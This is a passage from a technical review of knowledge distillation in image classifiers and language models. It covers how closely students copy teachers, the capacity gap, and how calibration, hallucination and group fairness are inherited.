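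Stanton and colleagues also tried many ways of altering the training images on CIFAR-100, with students learning from the average of five teachers. The best alteration raised student-teacher agreement to 86%, barely more than the 84.5% they got with ordinary images by raising the temperature to 4. Students of a separately trained teacher often agreed with the original averaged teacher nearly as well. Much of that 86% therefore reflects what networks of this kind have in common rather than copying.

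### Why students fail to match

A student might fail to match its teacher because it is too small, because it sees too few of the teacher's answers, or because training doesn't find the right weights. Size can't be the main reason, since students as large as their teachers also fail, and doubling the student's depth added only two or three points of agreement. The choice of images also made little difference. Students trained on images new to the teacher matched it somewhat more often, but agreement still peaked at about 85%.

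The remaining explanation is training itself. When Stanton and colleagues altered the images heavily, a student with the same network design as its teacher agreed with it on only 60% of the training images. In a simpler test with a smaller network and light alterations, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000, far more passes than developers normally use.

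They then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ and random weights $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or less, the student settled on a different and worse solution. At 0.375, it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. A perfect solution existed in every case, but the student reached it only when training started close to it.

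Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights did not make it agree with the teacher more often. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, against 77.2% when the student started from unrelated random weights. The shared starting weights were random, not those of a pretrained model, so this tests only one kind of shared initialisation. The test also measured only overall fidelity, so it doesn't rule out that a shared initialisation helps to pass on a particular trait.

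### Exaggerated confidence

Students deviate from their teachers systematically. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities $u$ that the teacher and student gave to the teacher's top answer for each input, using the scale $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$. They fitted a line to the quarter of inputs on which the teacher was least confident. A slope of 1.2 means that when the teacher's value falls by 1, the student's falls by 1.2.

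On test images the slope was above 1 in all 18 image settings, ranging from 1.03 to 1.60. Where the teacher was unsure, the student tended to be even less sure. This also happened in self-distillation, and training for about twice as long did not remove it. The inputs involved were mostly ones that the teacher, the student or both got wrong. The student corrected some of the teacher's mistakes and made new ones. The evidence is weaker for text classifiers, which were tested for exaggeration of high confidence. The slope exceeded 1 in only 7 of 12 text settings, ranging from 0.38 to 21.5.

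Their explanation is that gradient descent learns some patterns faster than others, and that distillation applies this preference twice. In linear regression, a model trained for time $t$ has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the target along a given direction in the data, where $\lambda$ is larger for directions in which the data vary more. A student learns from a teacher that has itself stopped at some time $T$, so its fraction is the product

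$$\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)\big(1-e^{-\lambda T}\big)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 4 for a strong direction and 1 for a weak one, and both models train for time 1. The teacher learns 98% of the strong pattern and 63% of the weak one, while the student learns 96% and 40%.

Fitting mislabelled examples depends mostly on weak directions. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels, the teacher had low confidence in those labels and the student had even less. The student was 72.7% accurate and the teacher 69.8%. This suggests that self-distillation tends to preserve a teacher's broad patterns and lose some of what it learned from a few unusual examples, though the proof covers only linear models.

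A student can therefore gain accuracy because it fails to copy its teacher. The relationship between copying and accuracy seems to depend on the setting. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, the students that gained most from self-distillation also copied their teachers more closely, although none did so perfectly. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance, and the correlation was negative on two sets of arithmetic problems.

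### The capacity gap

A better teacher usually produces a better student, but only up to a point. Beyond it, further improvements to the teacher make the student worse. This is the capacity gap, which Cho and Hariharan described for image classifiers in 2019. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it in language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the student's loss:

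$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's cross-entropies on real text, and $\tilde L_S$ is the cross-entropy the student would have reached without a teacher. $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. Everything after the first $L_T$ is the student's shortfall from its teacher. A better teacher has a lower $L_T$, but this increases the shortfall. The student gets worse once the shortfall grows faster than $L_T$ falls.

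The KL divergence between teacher and student grew with the teacher's ability in every case measured. As the teacher gets stronger, the student copies it less faithfully, even while the student's own performance is still improving.

The teacher's size affects the formula only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for longer can cause the same problem as a large one. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size alone determines the best size for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat that rule as a special case that holds when each teacher's training data is in the ideal proportion to its size.

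A simple example illustrates their explanation. Suppose the correct function is the sum of two components, each with coefficient 1, and limited capacity keeps the sum of a model's squared coefficients at or below 1. The student can represent only the first component. A teacher with the same restriction learns that component fully, and so does its student. A more capable teacher that can represent both components minimizes its error by giving each a coefficient of 0.71. Its error is 0.41, compared with 1 for the restricted teacher, but its student learns only 0.71 of the first component and nothing of the second, so the student's error rises from 1 to 1.04. The student does worse because the teacher reduced its coefficient on the first component to fit the second, which the student can't represent.

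When small image classifiers learn poorly from large teachers, the soft labels may be part of the cause. Li and colleagues found that making the probabilities of the wrong answers more distinct let small students learn well from large teachers again. That change should not have fixed the problem if the students' limited capacity were the only cause.

Later results on language models mostly confirm the gap but suggest it is less uniform. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, distilled 24 teachers into a student with 1.7 billion parameters. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student improved the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, one with 3.8 billion parameters by 3.5%, and one with 8 billion by 2.8%. These averages are noisy, differing by up to a point between similar teachers. On text like the training data, the two larger teachers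 helped more, improving the student's predictions by 4.3% and 4.0%, compared with 3.3% for the teacher of equal size.

All of this concerns pretraining on existing text, a limit that Song and Zheng note for the scaling laws, but there are signs of the capacity gap elsewhere. *SOD* (2026) reports that in ordinary on-policy distillation, a 0.6-billion-parameter student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. Other researchers have found the gap in students fine-tuned on a teacher's written reasoning, although *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) questions whether the usual evaluations reflect how much it matters in deployment.

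### Different architectures

Two networks can give similar outputs on the transfer set but compute them in different ways. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of an image, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts directly. A convolutional student trained on a transformer's soft labels will tend to reproduce them through a different computation, and it may not behave like the transformer on other images.

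Ojha and colleagues compared the layers of teachers and students using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. When a large convolutional network taught a smaller one of the same family, corresponding layers became more alike. When a transformer taught the same student, the student became more accurate, but its layers stayed about as different from the teacher's as without distillation, except at the output. The student also picked up little of its transformer teachers' insensitivity to colour or their vulnerability to images altered to fool them. Distillation did raise agreement between two convolutional networks from different families, VGG19 and ResNet-18, so a student can copy some of its teacher's behaviour without having an identical design.

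### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

That rise was very uneven. Ojha and colleagues trained the VGG19 teacher and its ResNet-18 students on ordinary ImageNet photos, then tested them on the same kind of photo and on five kinds of altered image. The first two columns of figures show the percentage agreement with the teacher. The last column is the rise divided by the independent student's disagreement with the teacher.

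| Test images | Independent student | Distilled student | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 75.6 | 77.2 | 7% |
| Sketches | 33.6 | 37.6 | 6% |
| Edge drawings | 26.3 | 31.3 | 7% |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 22.8 | 29.3 | 8% |
| Stylised images | 21.7 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Silhouettes | 12.8 | 31.3 | 21% |

Distillation raises a student's agreement with its teacher more on images unlike any it trained on than on familiar ones. Ojha and colleagues suggest that this is because agreement has more room to rise on unfamiliar images. Both networks learned the right answers for ordinary photos from the same labels, so they agree on three quarters of those images without any copying. On sketches, their answers depend more on each network's own tendencies, so they agree less often to begin with. The last column largely supports this explanation, since distillation removed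 about the same share of the disagreement on most of the altered images as on ordinary photos. Silhouettes are the exception, but the figure there is uncertain by about five points. In a pair of transformers, distillation removed 5% of the disagreement on ordinary photos and between 6% and 16% on altered ones, so room to rise may not be the whole explanation.

Testing students only on familiar data can hide much of the effect of distillation. In the digit experiment, only the teacher had seen coloured or photographic backgrounds. The distilled student scored 98.9% on grey digits and the independent student 99.1%, but on coloured digits they scored 91.8% and 72.9%, and on photographic backgrounds 67.9% and 56.1%. A test with photos from four collections gave a similar result. Distillation raised accuracy from 54.3% to 71.8% on the collection that the students had not seen, and changed it by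 little more than a point on the other three.

The teacher's influence is therefore hardest to see on held-out task data. If a developer checks only that data and finds almost no difference between the student and an independent one, this is weak evidence that the student has inherited nothing else. A better test uses inputs on which the teacher and an independent student behave differently, which may have little to do with the task. The digit student happened to pick up something useful, but a student could pick up a teacher's unwanted behaviour on unfamiliar inputs in the same way.

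## Confidence and calibration

A soft label sets a target for the student's confidence as well as its answer, so a student can become overconfident even while its accuracy improves. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% probability should be correct.

The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by the probability of the top answer. They find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the predictions:

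$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

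The ECE is 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points. Overconfidence in the upper two bins accounts for 10.5 points and underconfidence in the lowest bin for 1. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is informative. This classifier is right 67% of the time, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 67%, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

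### How a student becomes overconfident

Overconfidence often begins with training the teacher on hard labels, which keeps raising the correct class's logit even after the teacher classifies its training images correctly. The teacher makes more mistakes on new images, but its confidence stays high.

Suppose it gives its top answer 95% on a kind of image where it is right 80% of the time. A student that matches these soft labels gives 95% as well. If the student also copies the teacher's answers, it too is right 80% of the time and is 15 points overconfident. If it is right only 70% of the time, it is 25 points overconfident. Writing $c$ for the average confidence that both models share, and $a_T$ and $a_S$ for the teacher's and student's accuracy,

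$$c - a_S = (c - a_T) + (a_T - a_S)$$

A student that copies its teacher's confidence perfectly but is less accurate is therefore more overconfident than the teacher.

Temperature changes this result only if the teacher and student use different temperatures in training. With two classes, a probability of 95% corresponds to a logit gap of 2.94. If both models use temperature 2 in training, the student learns the same gap and gives 95% at temperature 1. If the developer divides only the teacher's logits by 2, the student learns a gap of 1.47 and gives 81%, close to the true 80%. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) reports this pattern for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Students had almost the same ECE as their teachers when both models used the raised temperature, and generally much lower ECE when only the teacher did.

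Label smoothing lowers confidence earlier, while the teacher is training. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over ten classes, the target for the correct class is 91%, and a student that matches the teacher will tend to stay near 91% too. This should help on images that the teacher gets right about 91% of the time, but it makes both models underconfident on images they almost never get wrong.

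Mixing in true labels can raise or lower the student's confidence. In the example above, the true label agrees with the teacher's top answer 80% of the time, so an equal mix of true and soft labels has an average target of 87.5%, which is closer to the true rate. That helps only if the student learns the average. If it can memorise individual training images, each true label pushes its confidence in that label towards 100%.

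*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an overconfident soft label as a blend of a calibrated distribution and the hard label, in which the hard label has weight $k$. If the loss gives weight $\lambda$ to the teacher and $1-\lambda$ to the true labels, the total weight on hard labels is $1-\lambda+\lambda k$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, the total is 0.55 rather than the intended 0.1. This assumes that the teacher's top answer is correct, as it usually is on its training data.

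### Varying the teacher's calibration

Much of the research on teacher calibration is about whether it makes students more accurate. *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge through Calibration* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) begins with artificial data with known true class probabilities. Over five runs with ten classes, networks trained on hard labels averaged 89.1% accuracy and ranged from 87.1% to 90.9%. Networks trained on the true probabilities, which are the outputs of a perfectly calibrated teacher, averaged 89.8% and ranged from 89.5% to 90.3%.

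Fan and colleagues then used temperature to vary the ECE of real image classifiers between roughly 10% and 50%, and found that better-calibrated teachers produced more accurate students. Temperature also changes how much small logits affect training, so calibration may not fully explain the accuracy gains. Kim and colleagues instead compared 17 teachers. The teachers' calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variation in accuracy for two student designs, while the teachers' accuracy explained 68% and 56%.

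Kim and colleagues also measured the students' calibration. They divided the teacher's logits by 1.5, which leaves its answers unchanged, and then distilled as usual, with a weight of 0.1 on the true labels. The table gives accuracy and average confidence on CIFAR-100, in per cent. Average confidence is derived from the published figures by adding the overconfident part of the ECE to accuracy and subtracting the underconfident part.

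| Teacher and student | Teacher's logits | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | unchanged | 75.6 | 86.8 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | divided by 1.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | unchanged | 79.4 | 88.7 | 72.7 | 89.6 |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | divided by 1.5 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 81.9 |

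The students' average confidence followed their teachers' closely, even when their accuracy did not. The overconfident part of the student's ECE fell from 11.1 to 2.9 points for WRN-16-2 and from 16.9 to 8.5 for ShuffleNetV1. ShuffleNetV1 remained overconfident because it had learned roughly the confidence of a teacher that was six points more accurate. Even when the averages are similar, confidence can differ on individual images, since students tend to be even less confident than their teachers on hard ones.

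This is good evidence that confidence is inherited, because only the teacher's confidence changed between the two conditions. Overconfidence can still be avoided, however. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra (2023) obtained calibrated students on four image datasets by altering the training images during distillation, for instance by blending pairs of them. Good calibration can also be lost in distillation. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that a student may rank the possible answers as its teacher does and still be poorly calibrated.

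### Forward and reverse KL in language models

For language models, the effect on confidence depends on the loss. SFT on rollouts sampled at temperature 1 should teach the student the same confidence as forward KL, since the two are equivalent on average. But if the student is trained on the teacher's top choice at every position, and the teacher gives one word 60% and another 40%, the target is always the first word and the student moves towards 100%. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained this way were calibrated against the teacher's top choice, while students trained on the full distribution were not. When a top-choice student gives a word 90%, there is therefore a 90% chance that the teacher would rank that word first, which can be very different from the chance that the word comes next in real text.

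With forward KL, a student that cannot match its teacher becomes less certain than the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove this for any model with a softmax output layer, once training has converged. Imagine multiplying all the student's logits $z_i$ by the same factor. At the optimum, a tiny change in that factor cannot reduce the loss, which requires $\sum_i p_i z_i$ and $\sum_i q_i z_i$ to be equal on average over the training text. Since $\log q_i$ is $z_i$ minus a term that is the same for every token, the student's average entropy must then equal its average cross-entropy with the teacher:

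$$\mathbb{E}[H(q)] = \mathbb{E}[H(p,q)] = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)]$$

If the teacher's entropy averages 1.0 and the remaining divergence is 0.2, the student's entropy averages 1.2. The same reasoning applies to ordinary training on text. In OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models, Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy closely matched the loss on whichever data each model had last trained on. After fine-tuning, the match no longer held on the pretraining data, so the result doesn't guarantee a match on unfamiliar text. A student of an overconfident teacher can still be overconfident, since its extra entropy may be too small to correct the teacher's error.

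Reverse KL has no such guarantee, and its gradient helps explain why it can concentrate probability on a few answers:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_i} = q_i\Big(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big)$$

The factor $q_i$ makes the update small for any answer the student rarely gives. Suppose the teacher assigns 50% probability to each of two answers, and the student assigns them 99% and 1%. The gradient on the 1% answer's logit is −0.49 with forward KL but only −0.05 with reverse KL. If on-policy distillation scores only the sampled token, that answer would come up only about once in a hundred samples.

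Measurements mostly support this. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student with on-policy reverse KL. On competition mathematics, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 6.8% of the student's. Adding forward KL at positions where the teacher's entropy was high increased the share of problems that students solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the student's size. This suggests that some of the lost alternatives had been useful.

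On-policy distillation usually combines reverse KL with text written by the student, so either could be responsible for the lower entropy. Zucchet and Linderman separated the two by training a small Qwen3 student on mathematics with forward or reverse KL, using either its own text or its teacher's. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with all three teachers and both sources of text. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of loss had two to three times as large an effect. In a toy model, reverse KL raised entropy when the teacher was very hard to match, but this did not happen on average in the language models.

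A low-entropy model is overconfident only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) measured the ECE of GPT-2 students' next-token predictions against reference answers. The forward-KL student had an average confidence of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.22, while the reverse-KL student had an average confidence of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.31. Accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.47 for every loss they tried, so reverse KL raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. Sengupta and colleagues call the forward-KL student underconfident, but its confidence was at least 20 percentage points above its accuracy. They also object that ECE penalises confident students unfairly when there is only one reference answer. However, a calibrated model would account for other possible words by spreading its probability across them.

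### Stated confidence

A language model can also state its confidence in words, such as "Confidence: 0.85", and a student can learn this statement along with the rest of the answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a worked solution. The teacher can justifiably state a confidence near 1 because it has the solution, but the student learns to state the same confidence without it.

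On science questions, one such method raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 0.90 to 0.97, but accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, and ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.486. Zhang and colleagues describe the higher confidence as worsening overconfidence, although the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight of their comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two methods. In some cases, confidence did become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On a tool-use task, Qwen3-8B's average confidence reached 0.996. ECE hardly changed, but the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085.

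To fix this, they replace the confidence in the training text with the student's success rate. If the student solves a problem in three of eight attempts, the target confidence is 0.375. On the science questions, this reduced ECE to 0.266, with accuracy at 50.0%. On the tool-use task, the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose to 0.555.

Self-distillation can also make a model steadily more certain, because when the student loses entropy, the next version of the teacher does too. Zucchet and Linderman saw the entropy of Olmo 3 7B collapse with reverse KL, but it stayed stable with an equal mix of forward and reverse KL as long as the teacher changed slowly.

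### Hallucination and abstention

Evidence on hallucination in distilled models comes mainly from students fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that such students, built on Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, hallucinated more than comparable models without this training. R1 itself was slightly more factual than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, scoring 28.5 against 23.8 on one measure and 79.0 against 76.8 on another, so the students probably didn't simply copy a fault in R1. R1's answers may contain facts that it has learned and a smaller student hasn't. If so, training on those answers would teach the student to make confident statements without the knowledge to support them.

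*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), which tested some of the same students, attributes the problem more to reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers. Among 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, most of R1's errors came from faulty reasoning steps. Both papers compare distilled reasoning models with ordinary ones, so neither separates R1's influence from the effect of learning to reason at length. Testing students trained on another teacher's reasoning would help to distinguish the two.

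In the GPT-2 study, Sengupta and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini grade the factual accuracy of answers from 0 to 100 for five teacher-student pairs. With forward KL, students trained on their own text (on-policy) scored higher in all five pairs than students trained on reference answers (off-policy), but by at most 1.1 points. Among the on-policy students, those trained with reverse KL scored higher than those trained with forward KL in four pairs, by up to 6.8 points, and 2.4 points lower in the fifth, so a loss that makes a student more confident doesn't necessarily make it less truthful.

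Abstention means declining to answer a question that has no answer or whose answer the model doesn't know. It is separate from refusing harmful requests. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models distilled from R1 on unanswerable questions. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a confident final answer. Tests that require an answer to every question can't detect this. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) therefore recommends that developers of distilled models for high-risk uses also test calibration and abstention on ambiguous or incomplete cases.

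### Comparison with an independent student

If a student copies its teacher's confidence but is less accurate, its overconfidence equals the teacher's plus the accuracy gap between them. Distillation improves calibration when this sum is smaller than the overconfidence of a student trained independently. Suppose the independent student is 12 points overconfident and the distilled student is 3 points less accurate than its teacher. The distilled student would be better calibrated than the independent one if the teacher were 5 points overconfident, since its own overconfidence would be 8 points, but worse if the teacher were 15 points overconfident, which would put it at 18.

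*GenRecal* (2025), one of the few direct comparisons, fits this rule. It tested models that answer questions about images. A student trained with ordinary fine-tuning alone made 520 errors and had an ECE of 0.21. With distillation, it made 360 errors and had an ECE of 0.13, close to the teacher's 340 and 0.11. Its average confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.71 to 0.58, compared with 0.55 for the teacher. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used teachers designed to estimate their own uncertainty. On text classification, the students came close to the teachers in accuracy and calibration, and sometimes did better.

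## Biases and uneven errors across groups

A distilled student can be more accurate than an independent one on average but less accurate on some groups of inputs. A group may be a class, such as a rare bird species, or a set of inputs about certain people, such as photos of women. Average accuracy weights each group $g$ by its share of the test set:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g P(g)\,\text{acc}_g$$

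Suppose one group makes up 5% of the test set and its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, while accuracy on everything else rises from 80% to 82%. The average rises to 81.4%, and only a separate figure for that group would show the loss. Wang reviewed 50 distillation papers and concluded that ordinary ones seldom report accuracy by group.

### Rare and difficult classes

*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distilled image classifiers with independent students trained on hard labels. It measured accuracy over all 1,000 ImageNet classes and over the ten classes where each model did worst. The table gives the change in accuracy from distillation, in percentage points, for ResNets of different depths.

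| Student's layers | Teacher's layers | Ten worst classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | −3.80 | −0.13 |
| 18 | 34 | −3.60 | +0.15 |
| 18 | 50 | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 34 | 34 | −2.60 | +0.42 |
| 34 | 50 | −2.05 | +0.39 |
| 50 | 50 | −0.43 | +0.39 |

ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images per class, so a loss of 2.6 points over ten classes is about 13 images. Chance could explain a difference that small in any one comparison, but the figure fell in all six.

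On the ordinary CIFAR-100 dataset, distillation raised average accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy on the worst class by 3.3. The researchers then thinned out the training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Distillation still raised average accuracy, from 43.2% to 45.4%, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 2.3% to 0.9%. But on a similarly thinned CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class rose by 4.4 points, perhaps because a few images are enough to learn an easy class.

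Distillation can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for some demographic groups. Lukasik and colleagues distilled random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict from census records whether a person earned at least $50,000. Overall accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

To look for the cause, the researchers sorted the classes of the thinned CIFAR-100 into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the sets, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the correct one. The student was generally even less accurate on these sets. The figures come from test images, since a large teacher probably classifies nearly all its training images correctly. The student may therefore never train on an image for which the teacher's top answer is wrong. But if it learns to generalise as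 the teacher does, it will make similar mistakes on new images. Nagarajan and colleagues found that self-distillation tends to lose what a teacher learned from a few unusual examples, so we would also expect extra errors on rare classes.

Lukasik and colleagues proposed relying less on the teacher for classes it handles badly. Their first method, AdaAlpha, gives each class $y$ its own weight $\alpha_y$ on the soft labels and puts the remaining weight on the hard labels. If $\bar p_y$ is the average probability that the teacher gives to the correct answer on held-out images of class $y$, and $N$ is the number of classes, then

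$$\alpha_y = \max\Big(0,\; \bar p_y - \frac{1-\bar p_y}{N-1}\Big)$$

With 100 classes, a class whose average is 90% gets a weight of 0.90, and one whose average is 20% gets 0.19, so the student learns the harder class mostly from hard labels. The other method, AdaMargin, changes the penalties for mistakes. In this example, it multiplies the part of the loss for confusing the harder class with the easier one by 0.90/0.19, or about 4.7.

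The next table gives accuracy in per cent, with teachers and students of the same size. AdaMargin failed to train on the thinned dataset.

| Student | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, ten worst | Thinned CIFAR-100, all | Thinned CIFAR-100, ten worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.38 | 23.64 | 43.22 | 2.33 |
| Ordinary distillation | 76.35 | 22.02 | 45.39 | 0.87 |
| AdaAlpha | 76.57 | 23.22 | 48.57 | 4.20 |
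| AdaMargin | 76.36 | 23.20 | – | – |

Both methods recovered most of the loss on ImageNet, but AdaAlpha did not help the 100 worst classes of a thinned ImageNet. On ordinary CIFAR-100, shuffling AdaAlpha's weights among the classes lowered accuracy on the ten worst from 56.6% to 53.1%. The benefit therefore depends on giving the teacher less weight on the right classes, which supports the idea that the teacher's errors cause part of the harm. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) criticizes older remedies for a teacher's systematic errors, such as raising the temperature or discarding unconfident labels, because they still train the student to imitate the teacher. The same criticism applies to AdaAlpha on any class where the teacher's weight is above zero.

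### A fair student with an unfair teacher

Ojha and colleagues tested whether a teacher can make a student unfair when the student's own training data would not. They trained small networks to classify gender using FairFace, a set of face photos labelled with gender and one of seven racial groups. The student's training set had 3,850 photos, with between 0 and 2,000 per group. The researchers chose this uneven mix so that a student trained without a teacher would be about equally accurate on every group, and it was.

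The teacher had the same design but was trained on 4,000 photos from each of six groups and none from the seventh, which the paper calls Race 3. It was more accurate on average than the independent student but did relatively poorly on Race 3. The researchers then distilled the teacher into a student using the student's photos, more than half of which showed Race 3 faces. The distilled student's overall accuracy rose, but it gained less on Race 3 than on the other groups, so its accuracy became uneven across groups.

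The independent student shows that the training photos alone did not produce the gap. A comparison with a student distilled from a teacher trained on all seven groups would also be useful, because Race 3 supplied most of the student's photos and the student may have had less to gain there from any teacher. The unfairness in this experiment was a smaller improvement, whereas accuracy fell for Asian men and Black women in the census data.

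### Temperature and fairness

Temperature partly determines how closely a student follows its teacher's strengths and weaknesses. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) divided each class's accuracy by the model's overall accuracy, so that a uniform improvement would not count as a change. They trained five models of each kind and counted the classes on which this ratio differed significantly.

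A ResNet-18 distilled from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet differed significantly from the independent student on 77 of the 1,000 classes at temperature 2 and on 408 at temperature 10. It differed from the teacher on 314 classes at temperature 2 and on 86 at temperature 10. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about 50 differences in each comparison. The distilled student's pattern of errors was therefore close to the independent student's at temperature 2 and to the teacher's at temperature 10.

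They also used two measures of fairness between groups of people. Demographic parity difference (DPD) is the gap between groups in how often the model gives the positive answer $\hat Y = 1$, such as "smiling":

$$\text{DPD} = \max_a P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=a) - \min_a P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=a)$$

where $A$ is the group. Equalised odds difference (EOD) computes this gap twice, once for inputs whose true answer is positive and once for the rest, and takes the larger. Zero is best for both, and the table gives them in percentage points. The tasks are recognising smiles in photos of celebrities, detecting toxic posts, and naming shapes in artificial images, where colours stand in for groups of people. The high temperature is 9 for the posts and 10 for the images.

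| Task and groups | Measure | Teacher | Independent student | Distilled, $T=1$ | Distilled, high $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, by age | EOD | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 4.98 |
| Smiles, by age | DPD | 9.41 | 10.60 | 9.97 | 8.86 |
| Toxic posts, by gender | EOD | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 |
| Toxic posts, by gender | DPD | 1.10 | 2.87 | 2.74 | 0.76 |
| Toxic posts, by race | EOD | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 |
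| Toxic posts, by race | DPD | 1.64 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 1.16 |
| Shapes, by colour | EOD | 0.00 | 2.81 | 1.67 | 1.01 |
| Shapes, by colour | DPD | 3.64 | 4.12 | 3.75 | 3.10 |

Distillation made the students fairer than independent ones by both measures, and more so at higher temperatures, until both accuracy and fairness got worse at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the soft labels are almost uniform. Every teacher in the table was also fairer than the independent student, so the simplest explanation is that a higher temperature made the students more like their teachers. If so, a higher temperature could make a student less fair if its teacher resembled the one in the FairFace experiment. Testing this would require fair and unfair teachers for the same task.

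Imitation can't explain why some students scored better than their teachers. For DPD, the measure itself may be part of the reason. The shape teacher was 100% accurate, so its DPD of 3.64 is the real difference between the groups in the test images. Its student was 92.8% accurate and scored 3.10, which it could only have done by making mistakes. EOD doesn't have this problem, and on EOD only the student grouped by gender scored better than its teacher, by 0.35 points.

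### Inheritance and amplification

Distillation itself amplifies a bias only if the distilled student is more biased than both its teacher and an independent student trained without the teacher. The second comparison is needed because small models are often more biased even without distillation. In the smile task at temperature 1, the distilled student's EOD of 6.02 was well above the teacher's 4.69 but slightly below the independent student's 6.11.

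In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) made both comparisons for shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in most training examples but not in general. For example, a bird classifier may rely on water in the background to recognise a waterbird. They measured how much accuracy drops on examples where the shortcut fails. The drop was often larger for students than for their teachers, especially for the smallest students. Using a larger teacher did not reliably reduce the drop, and in one comparison it raised the smallest student's drop from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

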